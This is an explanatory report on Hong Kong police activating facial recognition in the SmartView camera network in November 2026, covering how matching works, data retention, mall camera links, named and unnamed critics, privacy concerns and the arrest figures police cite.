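# Criticism of Hong Kong's SmartView facial recognition rollout in November 2026

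## What Hong Kong police switched on in November 2026

SmartView (銳眼 in Chinese) is a network of surveillance cameras that the Hong Kong Police Force has been building in the city's public places since 2024. On 16 November 2026 the force turned on the network's facial recognition, software that converts faces in images into numbers and compares those numbers to estimate whether two faces belong to the same person. Police say they will use it to trace suspects and find missing people.

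The cameras are mounted on lampposts, government buildings and police vehicles. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* web page lists safeguarding national security first among the programme's purposes, followed by deterring street crime, gathering evidence and keeping public order, including crowd control at public events.

In 2019 a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China set off months of mass protests in Hong Kong. Police arrested more than 10,000 people for taking part, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces. In March 2024 the city's legislature added its own law, covering treason, insurrection, sabotage, espionage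 and other offences. SmartView began a month later, though police had announced the cameras before the 2024 law passed.

### From the first cameras to activation

Raymond Siu, then Commissioner of Police, promised 2,000 cameras for 2024, with the first 615 to come in March. Asked in an interview about facial recognition, he would not rule it out, The Standard reported in *Police to set up 2000 security cameras across the city*. By July 2024 the authorities planned to use it, according to The Star's *Minister* (2024). Secretary for Security Chris Tang said they would adopt the technology but he had no definite timetable, according to The Standard's *Police CCTV cameras to have facial recognition says security chief*.

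A year later, in July 2025, Eric Leung Ming-leung, a senior superintendent in the force's operations wing, told reporters that police aimed to start using facial recognition by the end of that year. He said many of the new cameras already had the function, and police could activate it once the "backend", the central system behind the cameras, was ready. RTHK, the public broadcaster, reported his remarks in *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025). In October 2025 Tang told lawmakers that AI "will naturally be applied to people" but again gave no timetable, The Star reported in *HK to install surveillance cameras with AI facial recognition* (2025).

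Facial recognition was still off at the end of 2025. On 15 February 2026 Siu's successor, Joe Chow, said he hoped to have it "this year or the next". He named technical issues, the legal framework and public acceptance as the factors involved, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026).

Nine days later the government asked a Legislative Council panel to support about HK$4.07 billion for the next two phases of SmartView. The request, set out by the Security Bureau and the police in *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026), is the fullest official account of the programme. It proposes an "AI-powered video analytics toolbox" and mentions identifying "wanted persons" early, but does not use the words "facial recognition". Tang used them at the meeting, where he gave tracking criminals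 as an example of what the expanded system could do, RTHK reported in *Govt seeks funding to expand CCTV system* (2026). He also told the panel that cameras made up only about 1 percent of the cost, with the money going mostly to the fibre network and the computers behind them.

Leung told the press on 5 November 2026 that facial recognition would arrive within the month. On 14 November, after a passing-out parade at the Police College, Chow said it would start on Monday 16 November, as the mainland portal 中华网 reported in *香港警方正式启用人脸识别执法 提升防罪灭罪效率* (2026). On whether the system could recognise someone in a mask, Chow would not disclose its technical details or limits, in case offenders used them to escape detection, but he insisted that the force could deal with any disguise, Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) reported in *警務處處長周一鳴：銳眼計劃下周一啟動人面識別功能* (2026). The police activated facial recognition on 16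 November as planned.

### How the software matches a face

Systems of this kind generally scan video frames for regions that look like faces and crop them out. A neural network then converts each crop into a face template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people do.

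To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their templates. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. It approaches 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls towards 0 when they have little in common. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match.

No threshold removes all error. With a lower threshold, the software makes more false matches, pairing two different people, while with a higher one it misses more of the people police are looking for. False matches also increase with the number of faces searched. If one comparison in 100,000 between strangers passed the threshold, a search for one man through footage containing a million faces would return about ten wrong people, and perhaps the right one as well. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one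 is unknown because Chow refused to discuss technical limits.

CaraComp's *Hong Kong Police Force* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, describes the score as an estimate, not a confirmed identity. Errors are more likely with dark or grainy images and for some groups of people, so a person has to check the result against other evidence. Hong Kong police accept this in principle. The force said in a statement to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that officers will assess whatever the system flags and use other investigative methods before they act (Zhao, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, 2026).

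### Searching the past and watching the present

Police have described two uses. In a retrospective search, officers enter a suspect's facial features and the system searches stored footage from chosen cameras or time periods for that person. In a live alert, officers give the system a face to look for, and it notifies them as soon as that face appears on camera. The faces a live system looks for are called its watchlist.

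The police give a benign example of a live alert, in which a family provides a recent photograph of a missing elderly relative and authorises its use. The anoni.net community's *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports on the 5 November briefing, includes a case from the October trial in which an octogenarian walked out of a care home. Officers gave the system a photograph and traced the resident within 90 minutes of learning of the disappearance.

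Live alerts can also be used to find suspects, and Leung had already said in July 2025 that officers could enter the faces of both suspects and high-risk missing people. In another test case, police gave the system a robbery suspect's features, the computer detected where he appeared after the crime, and officers arrested him, according to 森焱 (2026), in *警方「銳眼」月內加人臉識別 至少 4 商場同意接入閉路電視*, on the technology site unwire.hk. Whether police are looking for a suspect or a missing person, the software also has to process everyone else's face in the picture to find a match.

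### How many cameras, and which of them can do it

Reported figures for the network's size are mostly consistent, although they seem to conflict. At the end of 2025, police had installed about 5,000 cameras of their own and connected about 6,000 belonging to other government departments and organisations. The reported figure of "more than 10,000" comes from this total of about 11,000, which was nearly a year old by the November 2026 activation. Some reports attribute all of these cameras to the police, including The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026), which describes more than 10,000 cameras as installed in the first phase.

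The 60,000 figure is a target for 2028, which the government expects to reach by adding more than 20,000 cameras a year. It too combines new police cameras with connected ones. The Legislative Council paper provides for about 6,500 more cameras between 2028 and 2031.

Police expect all of the roughly 60,000 cameras to be able to use facial recognition by 2028. 森焱 reported that they do not intend to run it on all of them at once because they lack the computing power. Live matching at five frames a second per camera would require processing about 26 billion frames a day, many of them with dozens of faces. A superintendent at the briefing said police would instead direct computing power to particular cameras when a case required it.

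Headlines such as CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) could be misread as saying that the whole network matches faces all the time. Police can use the function on a wide and growing set of cameras, but they say no camera matches faces until an officer requests it. The limit on simultaneous use is partly due to hardware, which gets cheaper. Police could ease it by buying more processors, so it may not last as long as a rule they chose to keep.

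Reports of the same briefing differ on whether the system runs round the clock. Hong Kong Free Press, an independent English-language news site, reported that a senior superintendent said it would not. The Chinese-language outlets am730 and Sing Tao Headline quoted the same officer as saying it can run 24 hours a day. The anoni.net community suggests an explanation that reconciles the reports: the police do not routinely match faces on every camera, but once an officer has approved a use, matching can continue day and night. That fits the superintendent's remark about directing resources to chosen cameras, which could include round-the-clock analysis, but it remains an inference. The police have not published a text that would settle the question.

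### The rules police have set themselves

Only trained officers in designated posts may apply to use facial recognition, and another officer of the rank of inspector or above decides each application. Each approval covers one use. The force told Global Times that only a small number of officers have access, and that it logs every operation and reviews it for compliance. The Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest, *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), describes two internal tests that officers must also pass before they view SmartView material. The case must require SmartView, and the chosen cameras and times must fit the purpose of the investigation. Chow said on the eve of activation that officers could not abuse the system or use it at will, according to Sing Tao Daily's *警方銳眼AI人面辨識啟動在即 周一鳴強調成效與私隱保障並重* (2026).

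Police keep footage for up to 31 days (some outlets reported 30) and facial recognition data for up to 180 days. Sing Tao Headline and The Standard reported that police may keep footage longer if doing so serves the public interest. The statement to Global Times, as Zhao relayed it, does not include this exception.

The 180-day limit is harder to interpret because accounts of the data differ. Hong Kong Free Press and The Collective HK, another local outlet, described records such as times and locations. The trade publication ID Tech also listed photographs of faces. The news site HK01 cited sources who said police can use the data to establish when, where and on which camera a person they searched for had appeared, even after the footage is gone.

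As of 8 November, according to the Chinese edition, press reports had not made clear whether the 180 days apply only to people whom police have searched for or to everyone who passes a camera. If they apply to everyone, the data is a half-year record of where the public has been rather than a log of police work. Police justified the longer period by saying that the data takes up little space and that they begin investigating some crimes six months or a year after they happened. That reasoning fits the broad reading better, since a log of past targets would help little with a suspect whom police had only just identified. But this is a guess from a second-hand summary, and a direct answer from the police would be more reliable.

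### Shopping malls

Shopping mall cameras are the next to join the police system. Police were studying the idea in July 2025, when Leung said joining should be voluntary, The Standard reported. In February 2026 Chow said the force was looking for busy malls and strategic locations. On 18 October 2026 Tang said talks were in their final stage. He added that police might need a live link to malls in crime black spots, and that whether it ran 24 hours a day would depend on the circumstances, according to 周砚之 (2026) in *香港要把商场摄像头接进警方系统，下一步是人脸识别*, on the mainland news site Guancha.

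Four malls have reportedly agreed to take part. The developer Sino Group owns Olympian City and Tuen Mun Town Plaza. Public housing bodies own the other two. Kwai Chung Shopping Centre belongs to the Hong Kong Housing Authority, and Sierra Life in Fanling belongs to the Hong Kong Housing Society. At the 5 November briefing, police said the first connections could come by the end of the year. Officers now have to visit each mall and fill in paperwork to get footage, but once the malls are connected they would view it from their desks. A superintendent quoted by ID Tech said facial recognition can run on these outside feeds too, but only to investigate crimes or look for high-risk missing people.

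Shoppers may not know that a mall's cameras are linked to SmartView. In February Tang told lawmakers that notices would inform the public in any area with cameras. By October he thought it might not be necessary to tell people about a mall's link to the system. Police have since said that they will encourage malls to post SmartView signs but not require it, reasoning that malls already display notices about their own cameras. Those notices tell visitors that the mall is filming, but not that police can search the footage for a face.

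Police say their own lawyers and the Privacy Commissioner, who heads the city's statutory data protection body, found the arrangement lawful. The anoni.net community could find no public statement from the Commissioner's office as of 8 November. In October, The Collective HK asked the groups that own 16 malls whether they would join and put up extra notices. Two replied that they had nothing further to add, and several, including Sino Group, did not reply.

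## Who objected, and what the news agencies reported

On the day police activated facial recognition, the Dutch news agency ANP reported "broad criticism" of the move but named none of the critics. ANP had drawn on Agence France-Presse (AFP). AFP's French report did not contain that claim and mentioned rights groups only once, in a sentence about surveillance in China. Several people have criticised Hong Kong's camera plans under their own names, but they did so before 16 November 2026, some of them years earlier.

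### The agency reports of 16 November

The Swiss newspaper Blick posted AFP's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026) on its website at about three in the afternoon, Hong Kong time. A few hours later, the Canadian site Noovo Info posted AFP's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), which is nearly the same text.

Most of AFP's report comes from officials. It quotes Chow calling the new functions a "guarantee" for law-abiding citizens, a line from his remarks on 14 November that Sing Tao Daily also reported. It also includes Tang's statement to lawmakers from the year before, followed by background on the 2019 protests and the national security laws. Only the last sentence mentions critics. There, AFP wrote that China already uses AI on a large scale in its surveillance systems and that this worries international human rights organisations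 and NGOs. AFP did not report that any of these groups had commented on SmartView.

Nieuws.nl published ANP's version online as *Hongkong voert AI-gezichtsherkenning in op straat* (2026), half an hour after Blick's, with a joint credit to ANP and AFP. In four paragraphs, ANP gave the official line about law-abiding citizens and reported broad criticism. It wrote that several organisations were extremely critical, and that there were warnings about automated censorship and the preventive suppression of dissenting voices. The Dutch verb used for the warnings is impersonal ("wordt gewaarschuwd"), so ANP didn't state who gave them, although the context implies that the organisations did.

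Ten minutes later, Welingelichte Kringen published the same four paragraphs, word for word, as *Hongkong zet AI-surveillance in op straat* (2026). The site credited its own editors and mentioned neither agency. The two pages are a single report of broad criticism, though someone who came across both might take them for independent reports.

ANP's text also contains mistakes that look like the result of hurried condensing. SmartView is the name of the whole camera network, but ANP treated it as a euphemism for facial recognition. ANP wrote that about 5,000 cameras already had the AI functions and that these functions were now spreading to public places. Police had put those cameras in public places from the start, and before that day they had used facial recognition only in trials. ANP also credited AI with nearly 3,000 arrests, which AFP's French report attributed to the cameras. An editor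 making these mistakes could also have turned a concern about surveillance in China into criticism of SmartView.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because ANP had material that is missing from the French report. ANP's last paragraph notes that in 2024 the European Union banned police from monitoring biometric data in real time in public places, with some exceptions. AFP had made the same point a year earlier in a report on Hong Kong's plans, which The Star carried and NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition* (2025) dates to 3 October 2025. ANP's editor may have reused that older report, or may have had a longer AFP text from 16 November, perhaps in English. CNA published an English story with an AFP photograph within minutes of the French one, and its summary lists the same uses of AI that Tang gives in the French text: monitoring crowds, reading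 licence plates and tracking suspects. If AFP's English service named the source of the censorship warning, the Dutch version left the name out.

Hong Kong officials acknowledged that some people were worried. On the eve of the activation, Chow responded to public concern about privacy, Sing Tao Daily reported. Two days after the activation, the police responded to what Zhao called "public concerns about data security". Neither outlet identified the people who were concerned, and both described the worry as one about how data is handled. The force's internal rules address that worry best, because they limit access and set a deletion date, but they do not address the objection that the police should not have the power at all.

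### Where the censorship warning may have come from

ANP's warning closely resembles a sentence in *The party's AI* (2025), a study of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to manage the population. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, had published the study almost a year earlier. ASPI's researchers tested Chinese large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and read procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. They concluded that the party was using such models and other AI systems to "automate censorship, enhance surveillance and pre-emptively suppress dissent".

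ANP's sentence lists the first and third of these dangers in the same order. It omits the second, enhanced surveillance, which would have been redundant in a story about surveillance cameras.

Censorship is also a strange thing to warn about with SmartView. A camera network can help police identify who attended a rally or put up a poster, but it cannot delete an article or block a search. The word makes sense in ASPI's study because language models can refuse to discuss a subject and can filter text and images. ASPI described China's visual surveillance as already well documented and presented its own findings as new. If ANP's warning came from this study, it was not originally about cameras, or at least not mainly.

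By November 2026 the phrase had been circulating for some time. The Human Rights Foundation repeated it almost word for word in a press release about the study. CNN quoted it in December 2025, along with a comment from ASPI's Nathan Attrill that AI lets the party monitor more people with less effort, and the Californian station KION also carried the story. An editor looking for background could therefore have found the same words under the names of two organisations, which might explain why ANP wrote "several".

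All this makes ASPI the most likely source of the warning, but that is unconfirmed. It is inferred from wording and subject matter, and neither agency named the institute. Writers on AI and authoritarian government often mention censorship and the suppression of dissent together, and a rights group could have used similar words about SmartView in a comment that AFP's French editors cut.

If it did come from ASPI, it was nearly a year old when police activated the system and was about the Chinese Communist Party's methods. It could still be relevant to Hong Kong, but someone would have to argue that SmartView is likely to develop in the same way. ANP did not make that argument or quote anyone who did.

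None of these reports names a person or group that objected to the activation itself, but that is only weak evidence that nobody did. Amnesty International, Hong Kong Watch, the Hong Kong Democracy Council and other groups that follow the city may have issued statements that the agencies left out, since short wire stories have little room for them.

### Critics who gave their names

Concern about facial recognition in Hong Kong predates SmartView. During the 2019 protests, people covered their faces to avoid identification and tore down a "smart" lamppost, which the authorities said only collected data on traffic, weather and pollution. The activist Joshua Wong asked at the time whether the government could guarantee that it would never add facial recognition to such lampposts, and predicted that pressure from Beijing would prevent it from doing so. CNN repeated his remarks in October 2024,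 when he was in prison on charges related to his activism and national security. According to Zhao, police now mount some SmartView cameras on smart lampposts.

Criticism of the present programme began soon after police announced the first cameras. In March 2024 the commentator Kris Hartley responded in Hong Kong Free Press with *Hong Kong’s ‘smart city’ ambitions depend on trust as well as technology* (Hartley, 2024). The article leaves room for the technology if the government can secure the public's trust in those who run it.

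CNN's October 2024 report, *Hong Kong plans to install thousands of surveillance cameras* by Jessie Yeung, contains the fullest set of named objections. Yeung interviewed three scholars, who did not agree with one another. Samantha Hoffman of the National Bureau of Asian Research, who studies the technology China uses for propaganda and security, expected Hong Kong to use its cameras more and more as the mainland does. She added that people who feel watched behave differently, whether or not the technology works well. Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute at the University of London, said the cameras could serve political repression if police used them under the national security law, and that the authorities had given no assurance that police would not do so.

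Normann Witzleb, who taught data protection and privacy law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was more cautious. He said that Hong Kong law differs from mainland law in some respects and acknowledged that the technology has benefits. But he complained that the police had not answered basic questions, such as whether they would scan faces live or only search old footage, and who could authorise a search and for what purposes. He said it was also unclear whether they would compare faces only with the force's own image databases, or also with pictures held by other public bodies or any publicly available picture.

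The police briefing in November 2026 answered his questions about live use, authorisation and purpose. His question about image databases is harder to settle, because the police account does not specify where a suspect's picture may come from. When CNN asked in 2024, the police said they would comply with the relevant laws and follow "comprehensive and robust internal guidelines", which they did not describe.

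Eric Lai, a senior fellow at the Georgetown Center for Asian Law, spoke to AFP for its report of 3 October 2025, a year after CNN's. He objected that no independent body effectively oversees the Hong Kong police and that the city has no clear rules on police use of AI, The Star reported. The same AFP report also mentioned unnamed critics of facial recognition in Britain, who thought it gave the government unchecked power to invade privacy. In both years, AFP added objections to surveillance elsewhere to a story about Hong Kong. AFP made clear which place the critics meant, but a careless summary can easily omit this.

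Most of the criticism in the weeks before the activation concerned related subjects or missing details. On 16 October 2026, the advocacy group Human Rights in China expressed concern about AI surveillance in its monthly round-up, the *HRIC Digital Rights Report*, and singled out Hong Kong's plan for an AI-powered "City Brain", which is a separate project from SmartView.

Two days later 周砚之 wrote on the mainland site Guancha that linking private malls to SmartView crossed an important line, because a property company's own security camera could become part of a police network. The article said that live links combined with facial recognition could turn a system for reviewing past crimes into one for locating people in real time. It did not oppose the plan and called the practical advantage for police obvious, but it ended by asking who could view the cameras live, what the system could recognise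 automatically, and whether citizens would know that a camera was connected.

According to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest, the Hong Kong weekly 經濟一週 said the authorities had not yet published details of privacy safeguards, the scope of data use or oversight arrangements. The digest's volunteers raised further questions, including whether people can ask to see the data that facial recognition produces about them.

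The table lists these critics in order of date, with the two unnamed groups from the agency reports at the end.

| Who | Date | Objection or concern | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Wong, activist | 2019 | Government could add facial recognition to smart lampposts | CNN (Yeung), looking back in 2024 |
| Kris Hartley, commentator | 30 March 2024 | Smart city plans need public trust as well as technology | Hong Kong Free Press (Hartley) |
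| Samantha Hoffman, National Bureau of Asian Research | October 2024 | Use will come to resemble the mainland's; people feel less free | CNN (Yeung) |
| Steve Tsang, SOAS China Institute | October 2024 | Possible political repression under the national security law | CNN (Yeung) |
| Normann Witzleb, Chinese University of Hong Kong | October 2024 | No answers on live use, authorisation or image databases | CNN (Yeung) |
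| Eric Lai, Georgetown Center for Asian Law | 3 October 2025 | No effective independent oversight; no clear rules on police AI | AFP, in The Star |
| Human Rights in China | 16 October 2026 | AI surveillance, including the "City Brain" (a separate project) | Human Rights in China |
| 周砚之, journalist | 18 October 2026 | Mall links cross a line; shoppers may not know of them | Guancha (周砚之) |
| 經濟一週, weekly | By 8 November 2026 | Details of safeguards and oversight unpublished | Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest |
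| Unnamed rights groups and NGOs | 16 November 2026 | AI surveillance in China | AFP, French service |
| Unnamed "several organisations" | 16 November 2026 | Automated censorship and suppression of dissent | ANP, on Nieuws.nl |

The scholars were all commenting on plans, and none had seen the rules that police described in November 2026. Anyone applying their objections to the system now in operation would first have to check them against those rules.

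### Who speaks in Hong Kong

Of the four scholars CNN and AFP quoted, only Witzleb held a post in Hong Kong. An obvious explanation is that criticising the police has become dangerous there, and there is a good deal of evidence that it has.

In June 2026, six years after Beijing imposed the national security law, Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had imprisoned pro-democracy politicians and activists or driven them into exile, and had dismantled independent media and civil society. It cited government figures of 401 arrests for "activities that endanger national security" and 182 convictions. Those totals cover every kind of national security case, from alleged conspiracies to social media posts, not only speech. The organisation also reported that the government often uses the offence of sedition against everyday speech, and that people can go to prison for peacefully supporting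 independence online or selling books about opposition figures. Police increasingly do not announce national security arrests, so the current number is harder for outsiders to judge.

In November 2025 a fire killed residents of a housing complex in Tai Po. According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities arrested a student and a YouTuber for sedition after they spoke out about the fire, barred victims from hanging banners on their homes, and kept journalists from accompanying survivors who went back to collect their belongings. Criticism of how officials had handled public safety was enough to bring an arrest, even though it had nothing to do with independence or the protest movement. A complaint about police cameras is at least as closely related to security.

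The government asked the legislature to fund SmartView's expansion. An opposition there might once have questioned the plan, but Human Rights Watch calls the legislature a rubber stamp. In the term that began in 2025, a record 27 of its 90 members also sit in China's national legislature or main political advisory body, and at least 45 hold positions in Chinese state-owned companies.

Human Rights Watch is a campaign group that has long criticised Beijing, and its June 2026 statement does not mention SmartView. Hong Kong's leaders reject its account of the city. Yeung reported their argument that the security laws were necessary to restore stability after 2019 and resemble those of other countries. The arrest and conviction totals, however, come from the government itself.

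Some independent journalism has survived, and Hong Kong Free Press and The Collective HK have covered SmartView. Residents will also publicly criticise facial recognition when someone other than the police runs it, as a dispute from the same week shows.

The management company of Laguna City, an estate of more than 8,000 households in Lam Tin, was installing gates that use facial recognition to admit residents. On 13 November the Privacy Commissioner's office began a compliance check on its own initiative, describing facial images as sensitive personal data. The anoni.net community's *香港麗港城的臉部辨識門禁與私隱專員公署的循規審查* (2026) collects the local coverage. One resident told Sing Tao Headline that they would not use the gates for fear of a data leak, and another found an access card quicker. A district councillor said on public radio that they had heard from both supporters and opponents, and that some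 older residents found the new system more convenient. The head of a housing managers' association said that residents had to consent and should have another way to get in. On 16 November, the day police turned on facial recognition in SmartView, the management company promised to cooperate with the check.

So the technology is not a forbidden subject in Hong Kong. The contrast fits the idea that people are more careful when the police are involved, but the two cases also differ in other ways. The Laguna City gates will affect particular people every time they come home, and a reporter can find those people at the entrance. SmartView is spread across the city, and most of the people it films will never know whether it has searched for them. Residents can also reasonably hope to persuade a management company.

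Readers can only infer how far fear explains the shortage of local critics, as the agency reports do not quote any Hong Konger who declined to discuss SmartView because of the risk. AFP and ANP may not have looked for local comment, since they could write the story from official statements, and foreign academics are easy to reach and used to being quoted. Some residents may support the cameras or not care much about them. Witzleb's restraint in 2024 also has an ordinary explanation, since one would expect a specialist in data protection law to ask detailed questions about authorisation and databases.

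Fear probably explains some of the lack of local objections, given what has happened to people who criticised the authorities on other subjects. Because speaking out is risky in Hong Kong, silence is poor evidence either that most people accept the new police power or that they privately oppose it.

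## Being identified in public, and the crime figures set against it

Chow acknowledged public concern about privacy on the eve of the activation. Police have better answers to some privacy complaints than to others. People may object to cameras watching the street, to police keeping the pictures, or to software identifying the people in them. Hong Kong has had street cameras for decades. On 16 November 2026, police added the ability to pick out one person and connect that person's appearances across places and times.

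### Seen, recorded, identified

Facial recognition removes most of the work of tracing a person's movements through camera footage. Suppose a woman walks from a clinic to a railway station. A constable who passes her doesn't know her and soon forgets her. A camera on a lamppost keeps her picture for a month, but the picture is unnamed and stored among millions of others. Without facial recognition, an officer who wanted to find out where she had been would need to know roughly when and where to look, then collect and watch footage from each camera. With it, officers can use one photograph to find her at the clinic, the station and any other camera she passed in the period they choose. Together, these sightings may reveal an illness, a faith or an affair that no single picture would.

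At the November briefing, Leung said that following someone through CCTV footage takes a great deal of manpower and time, and he likened the software to "thousands of eyes" for the force, The Standard reported. The privacy objection stems from the same saving in labour. That labour protected people's privacy, although nobody designed it to, because police will spend days tracing a person's movements only if that person matters to them. If tracing takes minutes, they can do it for many more people, and only rules will prevent them from doing so.

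Critics objected at each of these levels before the activation. In October 2024, Samantha Hoffman said that people behave differently when they feel watched, an effect that requires only a visible camera. Steve Tsang feared that police would use the cameras under the national security law. That would require recordings, though facial recognition would make them far more useful. Joshua Wong objected to possible identification in 2019, when he asked whether smart lampposts might one day recognise faces.

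周砚之, in the Guancha article of 18 October 2026, drew the clearest distinction between searching recordings after a crime and locating a wanted person live, and added that Hong Kong was still some distance from a complete system of that kind.

The Privacy Commissioner's office had drawn a similar distinction between filming people and identifying them in its October 2025 guidance on CCTV. According to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme*, the office wrote that the public does not normally expect cameras to identify faces or track individuals, so anyone who uses them that way must have strong justification. The guidance was for camera operators in general and did not assess SmartView.

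Hong Kong's Court of Appeal relied on much the same difference in Eastweek Publisher v Privacy Commissioner (2000), a case about a magazine that had photographed a woman in the street without her consent and made fun of her clothes. Most of the judges held that the magazine had not collected her personal data, because it neither knew nor cared who she was. On that reasoning, a camera that films a crowd may collect no personal data about most of the people in it. An officer who searches the footage for a particular face is in a different position, because the purpose of the search is to identify someone.

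Some police replies address only filming, not facial recognition. Before the activation, Chow said that society accepts CCTV far more than it did two or three decades ago, according to The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HKs CCTV network*. He may well be right, but the cameras people got used to could not recognise them. Police also say that SmartView cameras film only public places. That should reassure people worried about being filmed at home, but it doesn't address the objection to police following people from one public place to another.

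### Four people in front of a camera

The privacy objection is weakest for a robbery suspect, because police have a reason to look for him and could already search the footage by hand. Facial recognition mainly lets them find him sooner. This argument is less convincing when the grounds for suspicion are weak or the offence is minor. Press accounts of the rules mention no minimum seriousness, so police could also use the system to look for someone suspected of petty theft.

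A missing person with dementia has an even stronger interest in being found, and the search can be short. Officers need only the cameras near the person's last known location, and they have no obvious reason to keep the results afterwards. Zhao reported that police also gave the example of children lost in large crowds in their statement of 18 November. An adult who left home on purpose, perhaps to get away from a violent relative, is a harder case. A family can authorise the search, but that does not mean the missing person consents. Restricting searches to "high-risk" missing people helps only if officers check why the person left.

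Most people the software scans are neither suspects nor missing. *England*, an article on British policing from Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, notes that finding a few wanted people requires checking every face in the area. The intrusion on each passer-by is slight if the system deletes their facial template at once, but much larger if the template is kept.

A passer-by will also struggle to find out which of these happened. People filmed by SmartView, including tourists, can request their data from the police at a station, by post or online, using the Privacy Commissioner's standard form. But police may refuse under section 58 of the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance if disclosure would be likely to hinder the detection of crime. As of 8 November, the Chinese edition of the anoni.net digest had found no report clarifying whether such a request would cover the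 data that facial recognition produces.

A shopper in a mall connected to SmartView is worse off than a pedestrian, because the mall's own CCTV notice suggests that the footage stays with the mall. People who do not want police to be able to search for them cannot avoid connected malls without knowing which ones they are. Police say their cameras film only public places, but it was unclear from the press accounts whether this also applies to the mall cameras they connect. Hong Kong malls often contain clinics and tutoring centres, so a camera outside one of these can reveal more about a person than a camera on a main road.

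The Privacy Commissioner's office is checking the new facial recognition gates at the Laguna City estate. Residents there at least know when a gate scans their faces, because they have to stand in front of it. The management company has promised notices and introductory sessions, but its public replies do not cover how long it will keep facial data or whether residents can still use door cards, according to *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026).

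### What police keep for 180 days

How much privacy passers-by lose depends largely on whose facial recognition data police may keep for up to 180 days, which was still unclear two days after the activation. In their statement to Global Times, police repeated the limit and said they would keep personal data only as long as its purpose required, but Zhao does not mention whether the retained data includes people nobody had searched for.

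Police want to be able to trace suspects whom they identify months after a crime, which suggests keeping data on everyone who passes the cameras. Storage capacity would not prevent this. A face template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so storing a million faces a day for 180 days would take less than 400 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Processing power is a bigger obstacle. To store a template for every passer-by, the system would have to find and convert every face on every camera, and police say they cannot run facial recognition on the whole network at once. It may therefore keep data only on the people who pass the selected cameras during an approved search. Or it may keep only the times and places at which it found the person police wanted.

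The kind of data matters as much as the number of people in it. A record that a wanted man passed a certain camera at 9.14 is of little use for finding anyone else, but officers could compare stored face templates with a new face at any time. Photographs are just as useful because software can turn them into templates later. If the photographs that ID Tech reported show passers-by as well as suspects, the 31-day limit on footage protects people much less than it appears to.

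### What the crime figures measure

Police say that by 31 October 2026 SmartView had helped them solve 2,192 criminal cases and arrest 2,831 people. Metro HK's *天眼系統助警破案逾二千宗* (2026) reported these totals the day after the briefing. The day before the activation, Wen Wei Po's *逾萬支鏡頭升級 銳眼明天起能認人* (2026) rounded them to more than 2,000 cases and nearly 3,000 arrests. A day later, an ANP story on Nieuws.nl credited the arrests to AI functions.

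Facial recognition cannot have led to more than a handful of those arrests, because police switched it on sixteen days after the count ended and had only tested it before then. The network also has other AI tools, such as licence plate reading. On 14 November Sing Tao Daily reported that police had used SmartView to locate a suspicious vehicle and arrest a man over burglaries at two village houses in Pat Heung. A case like this supports having cameras on roads, and perhaps plate readers, but it isn't evidence that police need facial recognition.

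In October 2025 police credited the cameras with more than 400 solved cases and 787 arrests since the launch in 2024, according to The Star. That is about 44 arrests a month over roughly eighteen months. In the following thirteen months police made more than 2,000 arrests with SmartView's help, or about 157 a month. The rate more than tripled while facial recognition was off, presumably because police had more cameras and more practice with them. If it keeps rising in 2027, someone will probably credit facial recognition, but a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the software from that of the growing network.

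The totals also do not show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without SmartView. Police say that it "helped", which could mean anything from identifying the culprit to confirming a witness's account. The totals count arrests, and some of the people arrested may never have been charged. They are small compared with the roughly 95,000 crimes police recorded in 2024 alone, though nearly half of those were frauds, in which street cameras are seldom much use.

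On the eve of activation, Chow also said that Hong Kong, a city of more than seven million people, had no robberies in September, Sing Tao Daily reported. That month also came before facial recognition, and a single month is too short to separate the effect of cameras from everything else that affects street crime.

Later cameras may also be less effective than the first ones. Leung said the first phase concentrated on crime black spots with heavy foot traffic. If police chose those places well, a network of 60,000 cameras will not produce six times as many arrests as one of 10,000. The loss of privacy from each new camera need not shrink in the same way, because cameras in quieter districts fill gaps in the record of where people go.

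The October trial is better evidence for facial recognition itself. Officers traced the care home resident, who had dementia according to Metro HK, within 90 minutes. Finding someone that quickly may prevent a death if they are wandering in traffic or summer heat. Police also cite the arrest of the robbery suspect in another test.

Police selected these successes, however, and press accounts of the briefing gave no number of attempts or failures. They also did not compare the search with an ordinary one, in which officers ask staff which way the resident usually walks and check the nearest cameras. The anoni.net volunteers suggest watching whether police publish how often they use facial recognition, the cases and missing people it helps with, and the applications officers reject. Police could also compare similar searches with and without it, which should be easy while they lack the computing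 power to use it everywhere.

### When the software picks the wrong person

A facial recognition system can be right about almost everyone who walks past and still be wrong in most of its alerts. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people pass a set of cameras in a day, and police are looking for two of them. The software flags a sought person 90 percent of the time, so it produces 1.8 correct alerts on average. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 passers-by, which adds about ten false alerts. Each alert therefore has about a 15 percent chance of being correct.

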